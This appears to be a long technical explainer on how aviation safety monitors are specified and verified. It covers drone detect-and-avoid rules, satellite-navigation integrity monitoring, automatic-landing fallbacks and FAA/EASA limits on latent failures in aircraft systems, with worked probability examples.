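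Avoidance maneuvers can also cause near collisions. A drone may descend to avoid an airplane and cross the path of a helicopter below, or the airplane's pilot may see the drone and dive too. Suppose engineers simulate 10,000 encounters, of which 100 would be near collisions without the system. If the system detects 90 percent of aircraft and avoids 90 percent of those it detects, 19 near collisions remain. The aircraft would have passed safely in the other 9,900 encounters, but the system maneuvers unnecessarily in 900 of them, and 2 percent of those maneuvers create a near collision. That adds 18, for a total of 37 and a ratio of 0.37. The system now fails the medium level even though it detects 90 percent of aircraft.

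If the engineers made the system less sensitive, they might halve the unnecessary maneuvers to 450 but also cut detection to 85 percent. In that case, 23.5 of the original near collisions would remain on average and the maneuvers would cause 9 new ones. The risk ratio would fall to 0.325, just inside the medium limit. The less sensitive system would be safer overall, although it would no longer reach the expected detection share. Annex D sets no separate limit on near collisions caused by maneuvers, but it gives the risk ratio precedence over the detection share, which is the right priority in this example.

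The example also assumes, perhaps too generously, that the system detects dangerous aircraft as often as harmless ones. JARUS notes that private aircraft tend to carry less equipment than commercial ones, and that the mix varies from place to place. A receiver might detect 90 percent of all aircraft in a region, while the 10 percent it misses, such as gliders and crop-spraying airplanes, account for 30 percent of the near collisions at the drone's height. It would then detect the other aircraft in only 70 percent of near collisions, and the ratio would rise from 0.19 to 0.37, even without counting bad maneuvers.

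For the same reason, Annex D tells operators to choose equipment that suits the local traffic. Its example is an airliner-type collision-avoidance system, which locates other aircraft by their transponders. In areas where many gliders use FLARM, a different traffic-warning device, such a system will not handle every encounter.

### Combining several systems

Annex D allows an operator whose receiver detects too few aircraft to add another system, because the required performance applies to all the measures together. It warns, however, that the measures may interact and provide less total protection than the operator expects.

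Suppose a system detects 70 percent of aircraft and the drone avoids 90 percent of those detected, for a risk ratio of 0.37. If a second system also detects 70 percent and its misses are unrelated to the first's, together they miss 9 percent, and the ratio falls to 0.18. But if one is a receiver on the drone and the other is an internet tracking service that relies on the same broadcasts, both miss any aircraft that broadcasts nothing. In the worst case the second system adds nothing, and the ratio stays at 0.37.

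JARUS extends the warning to independent systems, since two systems that respond to the same encounter can still have unintended effects. For example, the drone's software might start a descent just as a ground controller watching a radar orders a climb. Both responses are timely and reasonable on their own, but the second command cancels the first. Each system might pass its own test, so an operator would have to test them together to find the conflict.

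### Who supplies the evidence

At the low level, 0.66 is a design objective that nobody has to measure. The operator only has to declare that the system and procedures reduce the collision risk to an acceptable level. Annex D treats ordinary commercial products as reliable enough and does not require operators to calculate their failure rate. The operator also needs a written plan for avoiding traffic, which can be as simple as having an observer call "descend" three times over the radio.

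At the medium level, the operator must supply evidence, including an assessment of how well the chosen tools detect traffic, how often they fail and whether the display lets the pilot decide in time. At the high level, a competent third party verifies the evidence, the loss-of-function rate needs a quantitative analysis, and the equipment must meet standards from the industry bodies RTCA or EUROCAE, or similar standards.

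Measuring the detection share alone would not take many flights. Detecting five independent, representative aircraft in a row supports a share above 50 percent at 95 percent confidence, and detecting 29 in a row supports a share above 90 percent. The difficulty is getting a representative sample, since detecting 29 airliners with transponders is little evidence that a system can detect gliders. A risk ratio is much harder to establish, because it needs a simulation with a model of local traffic, and a small company that inspects roofs is unlikely to have one.

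Equipment makers are better placed to do this work once for many customers. The UK CAA's *Detect and Avoid Policy Concept* (2025) reports that respondents to a 2024 British consultation asked what evidence an approval requires, and that some saw a need for a regulatory route that recognizes the makers' role.

Industry standards can also give makers and authorities a common specification. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (F3442, 2023) applies only to drones, of any design, that are up to 25 feet across and fly below 100 knots in low- and medium-risk airspace. SORA also covers much larger and faster drones, so a system that meets F3442 may not suit all of them.

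### When a person does the watching

If the pilot keeps the drone in sight, or observers along the route do so and report to the pilot, EASA accepts this as adequate protection in every air risk class. These numbers, the required level and its standard of proof then don't apply. The operator still has to write down how the crew will detect traffic and when they will avoid it.

EASA assumes that an observer can't detect traffic beyond about 2 nautical miles, and says the message to the pilot should take less than 15 seconds. An airplane at 120 knots covers that distance in a minute. A 15-second delay leaves 45 seconds for the decision and the maneuver, so a drone that needs nearly a minute to descend would be too late. The crew would need a faster drone or a lower flying height.

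Under the European rules, visual observation can also lower the air risk class by one step, though not to ARC-a, and this can lower the overall level. The rules treat human observers differently because pilots of crewed aircraft have long had to see and avoid each other by eye, and the rules for drones started from that practice. As a result, a camera that replaces an observer must meet a numerical objective, even though nobody had to state the observer's miss rate. JARUS leaves authorities free to demand more where they think eyesight is not enough.

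### Which numbers apply in Europe and Britain

EASA's text of September 2025 follows version 2.5 of SORA. Requirements still rise from none in ARC-a to high in ARC-d, but the step that assigns them contains no risk ratios and refers to Annex D for details. The 2025 amendment did not replace Annex D. The version in EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024) has the same loss-of-function rates as the JARUS original, from 1 per 100 hours to 1 per 100,000, and the same progression from declaration to third-party verification.

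EASA's wording is softer in places. It says the command delay "should not" exceed 5 or 3 seconds, where JARUS wrote "must not". The whole method is also only one accepted way of complying with the European regulation.

The British main text gives no risk ratios either and also refers to Annex D. An amendment to it was due to take effect on October 1, 2026. Unmanned Airspace's *UK CAA publishes new AMC and GM for implementing the UK SORA* reports CAA changes to the main text and Annexes A, B and E but does not mention Annex D.

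Britain assigns air risk classes in its own way, which can matter more than the exact ratio. Uncontrolled airspace is initially classed as ARC-c at every height, including below 500 feet, because unknown aircraft may fly there without warning. But airspace within 100 feet of a structure may count as ARC-a, because few pilots of crewed aircraft would fly that close. A drone inspecting a wind turbine may therefore need no particular detection performance, but the same drone would need to meet the medium level to cross a nearby field, unless the operator can justify a lower class.

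If the evidence falls short, the CAA refuses the authorization and sends the applicant a list of findings to resolve, and the applicant can appeal. EASA lets the operator change the flight, add protection, alter the drone or provide more analysis. After approval, the authorities may require changes if safety problems arise, but the European guidance does not specify a near-collision rate that triggers them. Under the rules for long twin-engine flights, by contrast, the number of engine shutdowns triggers a review.

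### The American dispute over silent aircraft

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. Drones would have to give way to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position but, in much of the low-altitude airspace, would have priority over those that do not.

This makes the other aircraft's transmitter part of the drone's safety monitor. If silent aircraft account for 20 percent of potential near collisions, a drone that relies on broadcasts alone cannot achieve a risk ratio below 0.20, however good its receiver. If it avoids 90 percent of the near collisions with aircraft that do broadcast, the ratio is 0.28. If silent aircraft account for 40 percent, the ratio is 0.46, which would fail SORA's medium level. The right-of-way rule determines which aircraft has to move, but it does not help a pilot who can't see a small drone from the cockpit.

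The FAA later reopened the question of whether drones should have to detect aircraft that broadcast nothing. Either answer imposes a cost on somebody.

The case for making drone operators pay is that they introduce the new risk and profit from the flights, while the people most likely to die in a collision are aboard the crewed aircraft. Many older airplanes, gliders and balloons lawfully fly without a transmitter. If drones didn't have to detect these aircraft, their owners would have to buy equipment or accept a greater risk for someone else's business. A drone that can detect them can also detect an aircraft whose transmitter has failed or that a pilot forgot to switch on.

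The case for requiring crewed aircraft to carry transmitters rests on cost and weight. To detect an airplane that isn't transmitting its position, a drone needs radar, cameras or microphones, which take up payload and can raise false alarms. A simple position transmitter is lighter and would also help crewed aircraft avoid one another. Few crewed aircraft fly as low as delivery drones, so requiring every drone to detect every aircraft might cost a great deal for each collision it prevents.

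Much of the disagreement depends on how many aircraft fly at drone height without broadcasting their position, and where they fly. Regulators could measure both. If these aircraft are rare and stay in known places, the FAA could require better detection only there. But whoever has the right of way, a drone that detects only broadcasts will have a high miss rate if such aircraft are common and unpredictable.

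Under the British guidance, too, the need for restrictions on other airspace users depends largely on the proven performance of the drone's detect-and-avoid system. Drone flights may impose compulsory transmitters, lower traffic density or airspace closures on others, and better detection should reduce the need for these measures.

The final text of Part 108 went to the White House for review in July 2026. Until a final rule takes effect, American operators need individual permission from the FAA for most flights beyond the pilot's sight.

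## Satellite navigation and automatic landing: missed detections and how low an aircraft may descend

Drone operators get their permission before takeoff, but an airliner's permission to descend through cloud on satellite guidance can lapse within seconds, because its receiver keeps calculating how wrong its position could be. The crew may follow the guidance down to a decision height, such as 200 feet above the runway, and must climb away there unless they can see the runway or its lights. If the possible error grows too large on the way down, the receiver withdraws the guidance, and the crew must abandon the approach or use a procedure with a higher minimum.

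The danger in satellite navigation is that a wrong position can appear correct. Integrity risk is the probability that the position error exceeds the tolerance for the operation and the crew gets no warning in time. To guard against this, international navigation specifications labeled RNP require performance monitoring and alerting, while those labeled RNAV do not, according to the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Adoption of Amendment 95 to Annex 10, Volume I* (2026).

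### How a receiver checks its satellites

A receiver calculates its distance to each satellite from the signal's travel time. It needs four satellites to solve for three coordinates and the error of its own clock. Four distances always fit some position exactly, even if one is wrong, so detecting a wrong distance requires at least a fifth satellite. Engineers call this check receiver autonomous integrity monitoring.

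1. The receiver calculates the position that best fits all the measured distances.
2. It compares each measured distance with the distance from that position to the satellite, and combines the differences into one test value.
3. If the test value exceeds a threshold, the receiver alerts the crew. With six or more satellites it can also identify the faulty one and continue without it.
4. From the satellites' current places in the sky, it calculates how large a position error one faulty satellite could cause without reliably crossing the threshold. This is the protection level.
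5. It compares the protection level with the alert limit, which is the largest error that the operation tolerates. If the protection level is larger, it withdraws the guidance for that operation, even if every satellite is healthy.

The receiver standard DO-229, from the American standards body RTCA, allows at most one false alert in about 3 million checks and at most 1 missed detection in 1,000 faults that push the position error beyond the protection level. With five satellites and normally distributed errors, the false-alert limit puts the alert threshold at 5.1 standard deviations. A fault must shift the test value by 8.2 standard deviations, 3.1 more than the threshold, for the receiver to catch it 999 times in 1,000.

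If one standard deviation is 6 meters, and the worst-placed satellite shifts the calculated position by 3 meters for every meter it adds to the test value, the protection level is 3 × 8.2 × 6, or 148 meters. This permits an approach with a tolerance of 556 meters, but not one with a tolerance of 40 meters. If the satellites later move so that the ratio rises from 3 to 12, the protection level grows to 590 meters, and the approach with the 556-meter tolerance is no longer available either.

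This reverses the calculation used for drones. The standard fixes the miss rate, and nobody measures how often the receiver misses a fault of a given size. The receiver calculates the size of error for which the fixed rate holds, and what the crew may do depends on that size.

For lower approaches, ground stations do most of the monitoring. The United States runs a network of them called the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), and the European Union runs one called EGNOS. Stations at precisely surveyed points measure the errors in GPS signals, and geostationary satellites relay corrections and estimates of the remaining error to aircraft. The receiver turns these estimates into a standard deviation for the error in its height and multiplies it by 5.33 to get a vertical protection level. A normally distributed error exceeds 5.33 standard deviations about one time in 10 million.

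| Standard deviation of height | Vertical protection level | Lowest decision height it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 32 m | 200 feet (alert limit 35 m) |
| 8 m | 43 m | 250 feet (alert limit 50 m) |
| 10 m | 53 m | Neither |

### The limits for each type of approach

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the requirements. The European Union's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) lists them by operation. The right-hand column adds how low an aircraft may descend under each set.

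| Operation | Highest integrity risk | Alert limit | Time to alert | Permitted interruptions | Lowest height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean crossing | 1 in 10 million per hour | 7.4 km sideways | 5 minutes | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million per hour | No descent to a runway |
| Flight near airports | 1 in 10 million per hour | 1.85 km sideways | 15 seconds | Same | No descent to a runway |
| Approach without vertical guidance | 1 in 10 million per hour | 556 m sideways | 10 seconds | Same | Usually several hundred feet |
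| Approach with vertical guidance | 1 in 5 million per approach | 40 m sideways, 50 m vertically | 10 seconds | 1 in 125,000 per 15 seconds | 250 feet |
| Category I precision approach | 1 in 5 million per approach | 40 m sideways, 35 to 10 m vertically | 6 seconds | 1 in 125,000 per 15 seconds | 200 feet |

These heights are lower bounds. Hills, buildings or poor runway lighting can raise the minimum at a particular airport.

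The permitted integrity risk is the same in the last two rows. To descend 50 feet lower, an aircraft needs a smaller tolerance and a faster warning. The speed of the warning matters because an airliner at 140 knots on a normal glide path sinks about 124 feet in ten seconds and 74 feet in six. Descending to 200 feet instead of 250 brings the crew about 290 meters closer to the runway before they must see it.

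A vertical error of 35 meters is 115 feet, more than half of a 200-foot decision height. ICAO therefore accepts the wider limit with two further conditions. In normal operation, the vertical error may exceed 10 meters in no more than 1 in 10 million approaches. When a satellite or the augmentation system has failed, it may exceed 15 meters in no more than 1 in 100,000. This second figure is the probability of the failure multiplied by the probability that the monitor misses it.

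Europe made satellite-guided approaches down to 200 feet possible in September 2015, when the EGNOS operator declared the new service level. Aviation Today's *Europe Brings First EGNOS LPV-200 Approaches to Paris* (2016) describes Charles de Gaulle as the first major European airport to adopt them on a large scale. Because monitoring on the ground had improved, aircraft already approved for the 250-foot approaches could generally descend to 200 feet without a new approval, unless their flight manual set a higher minimum. Crews needed no extra training or license either, according to Coordinates, a navigation magazine.

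### Dividing the risk between faults and misses

As with any other monitor, the remaining risk is a product. Here the integrity risk is roughly

probability of a satellite fault × probability that the monitor misses it.

ICAO's standards limit serious, unannounced GPS errors to 1 in 100,000 per hour for each satellite. With ten satellites in use, the chance that one of them develops such a fault is about 1 in 10,000 per hour. If the receiver just meets its standard and misses 1 in 1,000, then

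1/10,000 per hour × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000 per hour,

which is exactly the limit for everything from ocean crossings to approaches without vertical guidance. The calculation leaves no room for large errors without a fault, but ordinary GPS errors of a few meters are far too small to reach 556 meters.

An approach lasts only about 150 seconds, but a fault may have begun before it. If an undetected fault lasts an hour on average, the chance that one is present at a given moment is also about 1 in 10,000. With an allowed risk of 1 in 5 million, the monitor can then miss 1 in 500 faults, which is looser than the standard for receivers. Low approaches are harder because the monitor must detect an error of 35 or 50 meters instead of 556.

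The 15-meter condition allows still more misses. With the same fault probability, a monitor could miss one in ten failures that cause errors of that size and stay within the limit of 1 in 100,000. ICAO classes the consequences of such an error as major, a level below the worst, so it tolerates more risk.

These requirements cover only the signals. The Philippine aviation authority, CAAP (2023), notes in its edition of the ICAO text that they assume a receiver with no faults. Equipment approval has to deal with receiver faults separately.

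### What analysis proves and what service shows

The figure of 1 in 5 million comes from analysis, in which engineers list the possible faults, assign each a rate, and show that the monitors catch enough of them. No operator can demonstrate it by flying approaches before the service opens, because the rule of three would require 15 million approaches without a miss.

The service record is still unusually good evidence because the ground antennas do not move and their true positions are known to within centimeters. A wrong position can therefore be detected even if no aircraft was using it. The FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026) covers more than 300 million position checks at 41 sites in North America from October to December 2025. It counts a miss whenever the error exceeds the protection level and WAAS does not correct it within 6.2 seconds. This is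 a stricter test than integrity risk, since the error may exceed the protection level and still be smaller than the alert limit.

There were no misses in those three months, or at any time since the public first received the signal in August 2000. The smallest margin of the quarter was at Puerto Vallarta, where the protection level was nearly three times the largest horizontal error.

Twenty-five years at one site contain about 5.3 million periods of 150 seconds. If those periods were independent, a record with no missed detections would support a miss rate below 1 in 1.8 million approaches at 95 percent confidence, which falls short of 1 in 5 million. Forty-one sites would support a much lower rate if their results were unrelated, but they all rely on the same satellites, corrections and upper atmosphere. Their combined evidence is therefore equivalent to that from somewhere between one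 and 41 independent sites.

The ground monitors also had few faults to detect. WAAS sent about 155 alerts about satellites during the quarter. Even if each was a response to a real fault, 155 successful detections would support only the claim that the monitors miss fewer than 2 percent of faults.

Regulators treat false alarms and other interruptions more leniently. The ICAO limit allows guidance to drop out in about 1 in 12,500 approaches. The European Union commits to a rate equivalent to 1 in 1,000 in the core of Europe and 1 in 200 across most of the rest, and acknowledges that some regions do worse than 1 in 100. It states that these rates do not meet the ICAO limit. Authorities may still publish the approaches because ICAO's guidance lets them compensate with operational measures, such as barring airlines from planning a flight on satellite guidance alone.

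That difference makes sense because an interruption at 400 feet means a climb and a second attempt, while a missed error can put the aircraft into the ground. The usual trade-off between misses and false alarms also applies. On October 2, 2025, a geomagnetic storm disturbed the upper atmosphere and WAAS raised its error estimates. Parts of the continental United States lost the 200-foot service for 50 minutes that afternoon, and the FAA recorded no dangerous error.

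### Assumed fault rates and error distributions

The receiver uses the rate of 1 fault per 100,000 satellite-hours in its calculation but can't check it. If the true rate were ten times higher, the risk would be ten times higher too. Authorities therefore monitor the satellites independently. The FAA compares GPS with its published standard every quarter, using data from 28 stations (*GPS SPS Performance Analysis Report #131*, 2025). The UK CAA pays a contractor, GMV, for a similar check (*Integrity and Continuity Analysis for GPS*, 2026).

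The simple receiver check also assumes one fault at a time. If a bad upload from the ground gives several satellites matching errors, their signals may agree with one another and pass the check.

A stronger objection is that the factor of 5.33 assumes errors follow a normal distribution even in the far tail, where there are hardly any observations. If the true standard deviation is 20 percent larger than the one the receiver uses, the protection level covers only 4.4 standard deviations, and errors exceed it about 90 times as often.

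Defenders of the method can point out that designers inflate the actual standard deviation until the resulting curve covers the errors they consider possible, including rare ones. The WAAS figures are consistent with this. At sites in the continental United States, 95 percent of vertical errors were below 1.7 meters, which for a normal distribution means a standard deviation of less than 0.9 meters and a protection level of under 5 meters. The protection levels that the receivers calculated were much larger, with a 99th percentile of between 20 and 31 meters, depending on the site. With that margin, a 20 percent mistake about everyday errors would do no harm, but the margin is less certain to cover rare events that nobody thought to include.

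The upper atmosphere is the best-known source of such events. EGNOS models the atmosphere's charged layer as a thin shell 350 kilometers up. The European Union says this model is valid on ordinary days but inaccurate during high solar activity or geomagnetic storms, and calls this an intrinsic limitation of systems that use a single radio frequency. Receivers that use two frequencies can directly measure how much the layer delays the signal. Increased solar activity on October 11, 2023, and a geomagnetic storm on October 21 reduced EGNOS availability in parts of Europe, but the operator found no case in which an aircraft would have received a dangerously wrong position without a warning.

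The maps of promised availability leave out days with unusually strong geomagnetic activity. Where a map shows 99 percent, planners should expect lower availability during the most active years of the solar cycle. Crews then lose the guidance more often, but the limit on missed detections does not change.

The European document lists false signals, or spoofing, among the causes of poor performance and says that none of the listed cases compromises integrity. That is plausible for jamming, because a receiver without signals gives no position. But a transmitter that imitates all the satellites consistently produces only small differences in the receiver's test, and the ground stations hundreds of kilometers away never receive the false signal. The fault rates in the calculation cover broken satellites and don't include the frequency of spoofing attempts.

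### Automatic landing: disconnect or continue

The 200-foot limit applies to Category I approaches, as ICAO's *Annex 10 Attachment C* defines them. Category II goes down to 100 feet, and Category III goes lower or has no decision height. In Category II and III approaches, aircraft mostly follow the radio beams of an instrument landing system. They can also use a ground-based augmentation system, in which a station at the airport broadcasts GPS corrections. ICAO (2018) amended its standards so that this system could support both categories.

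Close to the ground, a monitor that detects a fault in the autopilot still needs a fallback. Designers have two options.

A fail-passive system disconnects when it detects a fault. In a typical design, two channels calculate the same steering commands. If they disagree, the system cannot determine which is right, so the autopilot disconnects, leaving the aircraft in trim and on its path. The pilot then lands by hand or climbs away.

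After a first fault, a fail-operational system completes the landing on its remaining channels, and it disconnects only if another fault occurs. It may have three channels, so that two can outvote a faulty one, or two pairs of channels, each of which checks itself.

| | Fail-passive | Fail-operational |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback after the first fault | The pilot | The remaining channels |
| Height limit under long-standing US criteria | Decision height of 50 feet | No decision height; an alert height, often 100 feet |
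| Lowest visibility along the runway | 600 feet (175 m) | 300 feet (75 m), if steering on the ground also survives a fault |

An aircraft at 140 knots covers 72 meters a second. With 175 meters of visibility, the pilot sees about two and a half seconds ahead, which may be enough to finish a landing that is already on course. With 75 meters, the pilot sees only about one second ahead, which is too little time to take over safely.

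Unlike the decision height, the alert height doesn't require the crew to see anything. If a channel fails above it, they climb away or, if they can meet the fail-passive limits, switch to those. If a channel fails below the alert height, they let the system land, since a second failure in the remaining seconds is very unlikely.

The difference can be estimated roughly if each channel fails once in 1,000 hours and the critical part of the landing lasts 30 seconds. In those 30 seconds, a two-channel fail-passive system will lose a channel and hand over to the pilot in about 1 landing in 60,000. A three-channel system will lose two channels in about 1 landing in 5 billion. The second figure depends on the failures being unrelated and on all three channels working at the start, so a latent failure in one of them would remove most of the benefit.

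For a fail-passive system, the calculation also includes the pilot's miss rate. The *GBAS CAT III L1 Safety Assessment Report*, a European study of automatic landing with ground-based augmentation, includes in its fault tree the possibility that the pilot continues the approach after the guidance fails. Equipment standards cover the hardware branches of that tree, but a pilot's reaction is much harder to express as a failure rate.

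### Demonstrations before the first low landing

The manufacturer must show that the aircraft lands in the right place. European certification rules allow, on average, about one landing in a million to touch down less than 60 meters past the start of the runway. Showing this in flight would take 3 million landings without a failure, so engineers simulate landings with varying wind, weight and guidance errors, and use a limited number of real landings to check the simulation.

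The simulation results depend on how the guidance signals are modelled. EASA's *Signal-in-space models for approach and landing simulation and fault analysis* (2022) provides acceptable models of normal and faulty signals. It warns that a demonstration with one navigation aid may not hold for another, because their usual errors and faults can differ.

The same issue arises when an aircraft equipped for Category II or III uses a simpler runway installation. Europe permits some approaches to 150 feet on such runways. According to EASA's *CS AWO.B.SACATI.119 General*, the probability of an undetected fault and the time to alert depend on the class of the ground equipment, so the earlier demonstration may not apply. If the pilot must recognize a fault by looking outside, the applicant should demonstrate this with the lights and markings that such a runway has.

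The airline then needs its own approval. It trains crews in a simulator, including for failures near the ground, sets up maintenance for the landing system, and flies trial landings in weather good enough for the pilot to take over. EU-OPS, the European rules that applied until 2014, generally required at least 30 approaches and landings with each aircraft type for a decision height of 50 feet or more, and at least 100 for a lower one.

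Thirty landings without a failure suggest that the failure rate is below about 10 percent, and 100 suggest that it is below 3 percent. Such a trial can reveal a badly maintained receiver, a confusing procedure or sloping ground before the runway that disrupts the radio altimeter, but it cannot confirm the one-in-a-million figure, which still comes from the manufacturer's simulation.

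## Aircraft systems: limits on monitors that fail unnoticed

A three-channel landing system can survive a failure near the ground only if all three channels were working when the approach began. Other airplane systems have the same weakness. Suppose a sensor monitors a pipe that carries hot air through the wing, and closes a valve if the pipe leaks. If the sensor breaks while the pipe is intact, the crew sees no warning and flights continue. But a leak would now go undetected, so one more failure, rather than two, could cause an accident.

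A broken sensor that goes unnoticed is a latent failure. Pilots notice a failed engine within seconds and land, but a failed monitor can stay on an airplane for years because it has no visible effect until someone needs it. Until 2024, American rules let the FAA certify an airplane on which a latent failure and one further failure could cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers scheduled inspections for latent failures, but only as industry practice. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect that September, set limits on latent failures in new designs of large airplanes.

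### How rare each failure must be

The main requirement, section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, limits how often a failure may occur based on its consequences. The rule states these limits in words, and the FAA's accompanying guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), adds numbers.

| Severity | Effect | Permitted frequency in the rule | Figure in the guidance, per flight hour |
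|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Several times in the life of a number of airplanes | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | A few times in the life of all airplanes of the type | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | Never expected in the life of all airplanes of the type | 1 in a billion |

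The figures are not binding. The FAA accepts results "on the order of" each one, which for the last two rows can mean up to three times the figure. Manufacturers calculate the probabilities from component failure rates. Nobody could confirm the last figure by counting failures, since that would take 3 billion flight hours without one.

The figure of 1 in a billion per flight hour goes back to the Concorde in the 1960s. British authorities estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They wanted the new airplane's systems to cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours. They assumed that an airplane has at most 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each failure to occur less than once per billion flight hours.

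A fleet of 1,000 airplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 90 million hours. One catastrophic failure that just meets the limit has about a 9 percent chance of happening in that time. If 100 different failures just met it, the expected number of catastrophes would be nine. The FAA does not treat the numbers as accident targets, and it relies on engineering judgment and fail-safe design in addition to the calculation.

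The binding part of that design philosophy is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely it is. The guidance defines a single failure as any one failure, or any set of failures that cannot be shown to be independent of one another. If one loose bracket could break the hot-air pipe and also cut the sensor's wire, the two count as a single failure, and the manufacturer has to change the design. Other rules cover a few cases, such as a burst engine rotor.

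### The 1 in 1,000 limit

Some catastrophes require two failures, either of which could stay latent for more than one flight. For these, section 25.1309 adds three conditions:

1. It is impractical to make the design tolerate a further failure, for example by adding a device that checks the monitor.
2. Once one latent failure has occurred, the remaining risk of catastrophe is "remote", or about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour.
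3. The probabilities of all the latent failures that could combine with a given active failure add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

The third condition limits how long a monitor can go without a check. If the sensor on the hot-air pipe fails once in a million hours and mechanics inspect it every 1,000 hours, the chance that it is dead just before an inspection is

1/1,000,000 per hour × 1,000 hours = 1/1,000.

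The manufacturer therefore can't allow more than 1,000 hours between inspections, which is about 100 days for an airplane that flies ten hours a day. If the sensor fails twice as often, the limit drops to 500 hours. The limit is also 500 hours if a second part with the sensor's original failure rate could have a latent failure that combines with the same leak, because the two probabilities add.

When the FAA's guidance applies the 1-in-1,000 limit to latent failures, it multiplies the failure rate by the full interval between checks. The limit therefore applies to the end of the interval, when an unnoticed failure is most likely to be present. The average probability over the interval is half as large.

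The other two limits still apply, and the rate of the second failure determines which one sets the interval. The table is for the same sensor and multiplies the two probabilities, as in the FAA's simplified method.

| Rate of pipe leaks, per flight hour | Highest permitted chance that the sensor is dead | Longest inspection interval | Limit that decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Design not acceptable | None | Remaining risk of 1 in 100,000 |
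| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 hours | Catastrophe at most once in a billion hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 hours | Both the catastrophe limit and the latent-failure limit |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 hours | Latent failures at most 1 in 1,000 |

The first and last rows show the effect of the new conditions. In the last row, the catastrophe limit alone would permit a sensor that is dead 1 percent of the time, and therefore an interval of 10,000 hours. In the first row, the design would also meet the catastrophe limit if frequent checks kept the chance of a dead sensor at 1 in 100,000. But people on an airplane with a dead sensor would face a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe on a ten-hour flight. This risk barely changes the fleet-wide average because so few airplanes would have a dead sensor.

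The 1 in 1,000 limit covers only breakdowns, so it is not a full miss rate. The manufacturer calculates the probability of a breakdown before the airplane enters service, and the FAA does not approve the design if the result exceeds the limit.

### The dispute over longer chains of failures

The FAA proposed applying the 1-in-1,000 limit to every latent failure that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply even where four or five failures have to coincide. The FAA agreed and made the limit binding only for catastrophic outcomes that result from two failures. In other cases, manufacturers must eliminate significant latent failures where practical and otherwise minimize how long they last. Two accepted ways of minimizing that time are meeting the 1-in-1,000 limit and ensuring that the failure lasts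 no more than one flight.

Garmin's argument is sound if the failures are independent. Suppose a catastrophe requires an active failure, which happens once in 100,000 hours, while two monitors are not working. If each monitor is not working 1 percent of the time, both are out 1 time in 10,000, and the catastrophe happens once in a billion hours. The airplane then meets the overall limit even though neither monitor meets the 1-in-1,000 figure.

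But if the same faulty repair disables both monitors, they could both be not working nearly 1 percent of the time. The catastrophe would then happen about once in 10 million hours, 100 times the permitted rate. The narrower limit therefore depends more heavily on the manufacturer's evidence that the monitors are independent.

### Inspections, self-tests and longer intervals

The FAA considers periodic inspections a poor substitute for automatic detection. It wants manufacturers to use current technology to detect latent failures as they happen, or at least to build in a test that runs at startup or before the first flight of the day.

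Such a test can greatly extend the time between inspections, depending on its diagnostic coverage, the share of failures it finds. Suppose the hot-air sensor tests itself before every five-hour flight. If the test finds 95 percent of the sensor's failures, the remaining 5 percent occur once in 20 million hours, and mechanics could inspect the sensor about every 20,000 hours instead of every 1,000. If the test finds only half of the failures, the interval is about 2,000 hours.

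If a design depends on an inspection, the manufacturer may have to make that inspection a certification maintenance requirement. This is a mandatory task in the airplane's maintenance instructions, and an airline may not fly the airplane if the task is overdue. The FAA allows small adjustments to the interval and, in exceptional cases, short extensions, because the probability calculations are uncertain. It also accepts a longer interval if meeting the 1-in-1,000 figure would require complicated work on the flight line, where mechanics are more likely to make a mistake.

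Service data can also extend an interval. When a new kind of system has no reliable failure data, the FAA expects the manufacturer to make cautious assumptions, which the manufacturer can relax after collecting data in operation. If engineers assume that a new sensor fails once in 200,000 hours, mechanics have to inspect it every 200 hours. If inspections then find no failures in 3 million hours, the data support a rate below one failure per million hours at 95 percent confidence, and the interval could rise to 1,000 hours. A fleet of 100 airplanes with one sensor each, flying 3,000 hours a year, would take ten years to accumulate that many hours.

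An airline may sometimes fly with a monitor that it knows is broken. The manufacturer can propose a list of equipment that is allowed to be out of order during flight, with precautions such as extra checks or a different crew procedure. If the broken equipment affects the probability of a hazardous or catastrophic failure, the FAA may limit the number of flights or hours the aircraft can fly with that equipment broken.

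### Missed warnings and the pilot's response

Many monitors on an airplane warn the crew rather than act on their own. The FAA's guidance treats the loss of such a warning as a major failure unless the manufacturer shows otherwise, so the loss should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. If an unannounced failure would be catastrophic, the combination of the failure and the missing warning must meet the same probability limit as any other catastrophic failure. The guidance also requires manufacturers to assess false alarms, but it sets no limit on how often they may happen.

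The calculation leaves out the pilot's miss rate. The FAA does not consider quantifying crew errors feasible. Manufacturers must instead verify, in a simulator if necessary, that pilots will recognize the warning and can respond in time without an excessive workload. If they verify this, the safety analysis may assume that pilots respond correctly, which amounts to a miss rate of zero. The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019 showed that safety can depend heavily on this assumption.

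Some monitors protect against events outside the system, such as a fire in the cargo hold. In limited cases, the FAA accepts fire protection without a backup, provided a single failure disables it no more often than the limit for major failures allows. That limit is much looser than 1 in a billion because the failure does harm only if there is also a fire.

### How the European rule differs

EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24* introduced the same 1-in-1,000 limit in January 2020, more than four years before the FAA did. American manufacturers that sold airplanes in Europe already had to meet it, so the FAA expected its own rule to cost them little.

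The American and European rules still differ in a few ways. Only the American rule waives the duty to eliminate latent failures or shorten their duration when the system would meet the probability limits even with the latent failure already present. The FAA also exempts jammed flight controls from all the probability requirements in this part of the rule because it considers the probabilities impractical to determine. EASA exempts them only from the ban on catastrophic single failures.

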